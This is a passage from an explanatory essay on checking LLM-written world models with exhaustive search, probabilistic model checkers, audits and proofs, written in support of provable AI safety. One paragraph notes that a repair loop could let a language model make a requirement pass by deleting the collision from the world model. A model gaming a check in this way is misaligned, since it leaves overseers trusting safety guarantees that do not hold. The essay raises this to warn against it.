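Rules like these are useful for safety because people can write them without a correct simulator. A fire officer can require an alarm to sound within five seconds of smoke without knowing how to simulate the building. However, the scripts check only the logged runs, so like other sampling tests they can miss rare events. The benchmark's descriptions also came from existing simulators and were made deliberately strict, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a description leaves out a rule.

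### All 5,478 positions of tic-tac-toe

An exhaustive comparison leaves no reachable state untested. To check a generated tic-tac-toe program, Aguilar Martín had software start from the empty board and try every legal move until no new states appeared. The search covered 5,478 states and 16,167 transitions. The program agreed with the true rules on every move, result and ending that a planner could query.

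It did differ from them in 880 finished positions, where it still listed legal moves. This does no harm here, because a planner never needs a list of moves after the game has ended. But software that detects the end of a game by an empty list of moves would miss it, so whether the program counts as correct depends on its use.

Trike on a board of side 6 already has more than three million reachable positions, and the chess variant has far more. The comparison also requires the true rules, which nobody has for a hospital or a power grid.

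### From a description to a model checker

A model checker also goes through every reachable state, but it checks the model against a stated property, so it doesn't need the true rules. For models with random choices, engineers often write the property in a logic called PCTL, which can express requirements such as "the probability of ever hitting a worker is below one in a million". PRISM and Storm are widely used checkers for such models.

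Language models have written few models of this kind. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) covers 34 peer-reviewed papers published up to April 2026, selected from 1,193 search results. In seven of them, language models wrote formal models for a model checker. Only one of the seven produced Markov decision processes, which list the states, the actions and the probability of each result.

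That paper is *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* by Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025). Its examples include an automated vehicle that has to cross a factory without hitting workers. The process has four steps:

1. A language model turns a description into facts, actions and rewards in Prolog, a language for logical rules.
2. A person checks these and corrects mistakes.
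3. Ordinary software starts from the initial state, applies every possible action, and records each new state until there are none left.
4. Storm finds the best action for every state, and the robot receives the result as a table.

Storm's answer is optimal for the recorded states and probabilities, but the third step adds assumptions. If one effect of an action can lead to several states, the software divides that effect's probability equally between them. For example, if a person will put a block on one of two free pillars, each pillar gets 50 percent, even if people nearly always choose the closer one. If an effect would remove a fact that isn't true at that point, the software records that nothing happens. This keeps the model consistent, but a mistake in the Prolog rules can then appear in the model as an action with no consequences.

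Another system, *PAT-Agent* (2025), has a language model repair the formal model using counterexamples from the checker. Each counterexample is a sequence of events that violates a requirement. After these repairs, the formal models for all 40 tasks met their requirements.

That loop makes sense for designing a system, where a failed requirement means the design needs to change, but it could be dangerous for a world model. If the requirement is that the vehicle never hits a worker and the real vehicle can hit one, the easiest fix is to delete the collision from the model. For a safety argument, the language model may change the vehicle's behaviour but must change the world model only if new evidence contradicts it.

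Other projects check an AI's plan instead of a world model. *VeriPlan* (2025) translates a plan written by a language model into PRISM's language and checks it against the user's rules. This can catch two steps scheduled in the wrong order, but the plan doesn't describe how the world will respond. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), a survey, found no study in its collection that applied PRISM-style checks of PCTL properties to such plans.

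### Why arbitrary Python is hard to check

A model checker needs every possible next state, with its probability, before it starts, but a Python function returns only one next state each time it runs. If the function calls a random number generator, running it repeatedly gives only samples, which is why POMDP Coder had to estimate coverage. Python programs can also contain loops that never end, numbers of any size and calls to outside libraries. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it reaches a given state.

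For a small world, a modest restriction is enough. The function has to return a list of outcomes with their probabilities instead of picking one. For the lock that sometimes sticks, it could return

```python
[(0.83, door_open), (0.17, door_still_locked)]
```

Here 0.83 is the average over worn and sound locks (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9). Software can then call the function for every reachable state and pass the complete list to Storm.

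But this version wrongly treats each turn of the key as failing independently with a probability of 0.17, which makes the probability of two failures in a row 2.9 percent. In the original program it is 7.3 percent, because one failure raises the probability that the lock is worn from 10 to 47 percent, which makes a second failure more likely. To match the original, the state also has to record whether the lock is worn, which doubles the number of states from 52 to 104.

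The doubling quickly becomes a problem, since twenty more yes-or-no facts would raise the original 52 states to as many as 54 million. Continuous quantities have to be divided into steps. A cart with 2,000 possible positions and 1,000 possible speeds has two million states, and letting it move in a second dimension makes that four trillion. Model checkers can group states together, but someone still has to decide which details to leave out and may omit one that matters.

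Restricting the language can also make programs harder for the language model to write. The DEVS study compared free-form Python with code that had to follow the DEVS structure. The table shows the share of tests in which the program ran properly, followed by its score on the rules.

| How the language model wrote the program | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form Python | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.51 |
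| DEVS, all at once | 0.45 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| DEVS, with the components planned first | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.59 |

Imposing the structure lowered every score, but planning the components first more than made up for it. The components still contain ordinary Python, so a model checker couldn't read them directly. In one of the papers that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed, GPT-4 wrote models in Rebeca, a specialised modelling language, and none compiled at the first attempt. In another, GPT-5 was good at writing input for the model checker NuSMV, while GPT-4o was much worse. Unfamiliar syntax is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but there are still limits on what a finite model can include.

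### 63 percent or 86 percent

Suppose a language model describes a robot that works for 1,000 steps and fails with a probability of 0.001 at each step. In PRISM's language, the model is short:

```
dtmc
module robot
  step   : [0..1000] init 0;
  failed : bool init false;
  [] !failed & step < 1000 -> 0.999 : (step' = step + 1)
                            + 0.001 : (failed' = true);
  [] failed | step = 1000  -> true;
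endmodule
```

The property `P=? [ F failed ]` asks for the probability that the robot ever fails. The model has 2,001 reachable states. The checker can work backwards from the last step, using the fact that the robot either fails now or survives and faces one step fewer. With failure probability *p* and *k* steps left, this gives

$$f_0 = 0, \qquad f_k = p + (1-p)\,f_{k-1}, \qquad \text{so}\quad f_{1000} = 1-(1-p)^{1000}$$

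For *p* = 0.001, the result is 63 percent. If the real probability is 0.002, the correct answer is 86 percent. Both calculations are exact, and a reader can't tell from the first result whether 0.001 is wrong.

One remedy is to give the checker a range for the failure probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes uncertain Markov models, which represent limited knowledge of the probabilities themselves. With a range from 0.0005 to 0.002, the answer becomes between 39 and 86 percent. This reflects the uncertainty better, but the true value has to lie within the range, and only observations of the robot can establish that. In 1,000 real steps, failure rates of 0.001 and 0.002 produce one and two failures on average, which is too few to tell the rates apart. In 10,000 steps they produce about 10 and 20, which is usually enough.

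The same arithmetic limits a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of *n* steps. If a verifier proves that the AI's behaviour is safe in the model, it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, even a perfect proof guarantees only a 37 percent probability that the proven property holds. Raising that to 99 percent requires an ε of at most about 0.00001. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 independent test steps without an error, and those steps would have to come from the situations the AI will meet in use.

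Ranges and error rates also don't help when the model omits an effect entirely. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. A checker can handle this, but if the list allows a pedestrian to jump in front of the car at any moment, the car is safe only if it stays parked. Removing an entry to make driving possible adds an assumption that people won't act that way, which needs evidence.

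### What a human reader can find

A generated program reaches level 3 only if experts audit it fully, so its rating depends on how well people find faults in it. Dainese and colleagues recommend an expert check, and Saccon and colleagues build one into their process, but neither group measured how many faults the expert finds. Djaffal and colleagues designed a human review of their models but had not yet carried it out. The case for readable world models therefore rests mostly on examples.

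In those examples, a reader can most easily spot explicit errors, such as a rule that gives the player bullets, a comment about fixed opponent values, or a friction of −0.13. A wrong but plausible constant is harder to notice, since 0.6 looks as reasonable as 0.85 for the probability of hearing the tiger correctly. An omission is even harder to notice, because every line that remains can be correct, as in the cart program without the wall.

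The review that Djaffal and colleagues designed could help catch omissions because the reviewers work only from the description of the situation. They mark the features that a model must, may or must not include before anyone compares the list with the program. A reviewer who first wrote down everything that could stop a cart would be more likely to notice that the code leaves out the wall, provided they thought of walls.

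Researchers could measure this directly by planting invented rules, wrong constants and omissions in otherwise correct programs and counting how many of each kind experts find. Success rates from ordinary code review might not carry over, because a code reviewer usually has written requirements to compare the program with.

Model checkers can make the auditor's job easier. A counterexample is a specific sequence of events, and an expert can judge whether it could really happen without reading 4,000 lines of rules. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study in which language models explained counterexamples in plain English, but many of the explanations were wrong. A bigger limitation is that counterexamples can only show harms that the world model already includes.

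### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees were very burdensome even for simple properties of software, because they required scarce specialists. They expected AI to take over much of that work, and this is now happening. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write planning programs and proofs of their correctness in the proof language Lean. A small piece of trusted software checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

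People still have to read the proof's assumptions. In that study, the formal description of the planning domain was part of the prompt. The proof shows that the planner works in the domain as described, but not that the description matches a real warehouse. If the description omits a locked door, a language model can rigorously prove that a plan is safe even when it isn't safe in the warehouse.

Making proofs easy to produce removes one of the main obstacles that the 2024 paper identified, but the accuracy of the world model remains an obstacle and looks harder to overcome. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* similarly argues that once a program reproduces its declared rules exactly, any remaining errors lie in the rules themselves or in how the system perceives the state.

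Proofs can reduce how much people have to check against reality. If engineers trust a detailed physical model of a machine, a language model could write a much simpler one and prove that it includes every behavior the detailed model allows. A model checker could then work with the simple model. This is the idea behind level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues note, however, that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured.

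The prospects are better where the relevant part of the world is small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The world model for such a synthesiser might have to cover little more than the machine's inputs and the chemistry it performs, and people could check both thoroughly.

For a car on a public road, they propose monitors that check while driving whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. The backup has a simpler specification and relies on weaker assumptions. This is a sensible addition to any generated world model, but the monitor has to detect the problem in time. Aguilar Martín's cart also compared its predictions with what happened, but it detected the wall only when it hit it.
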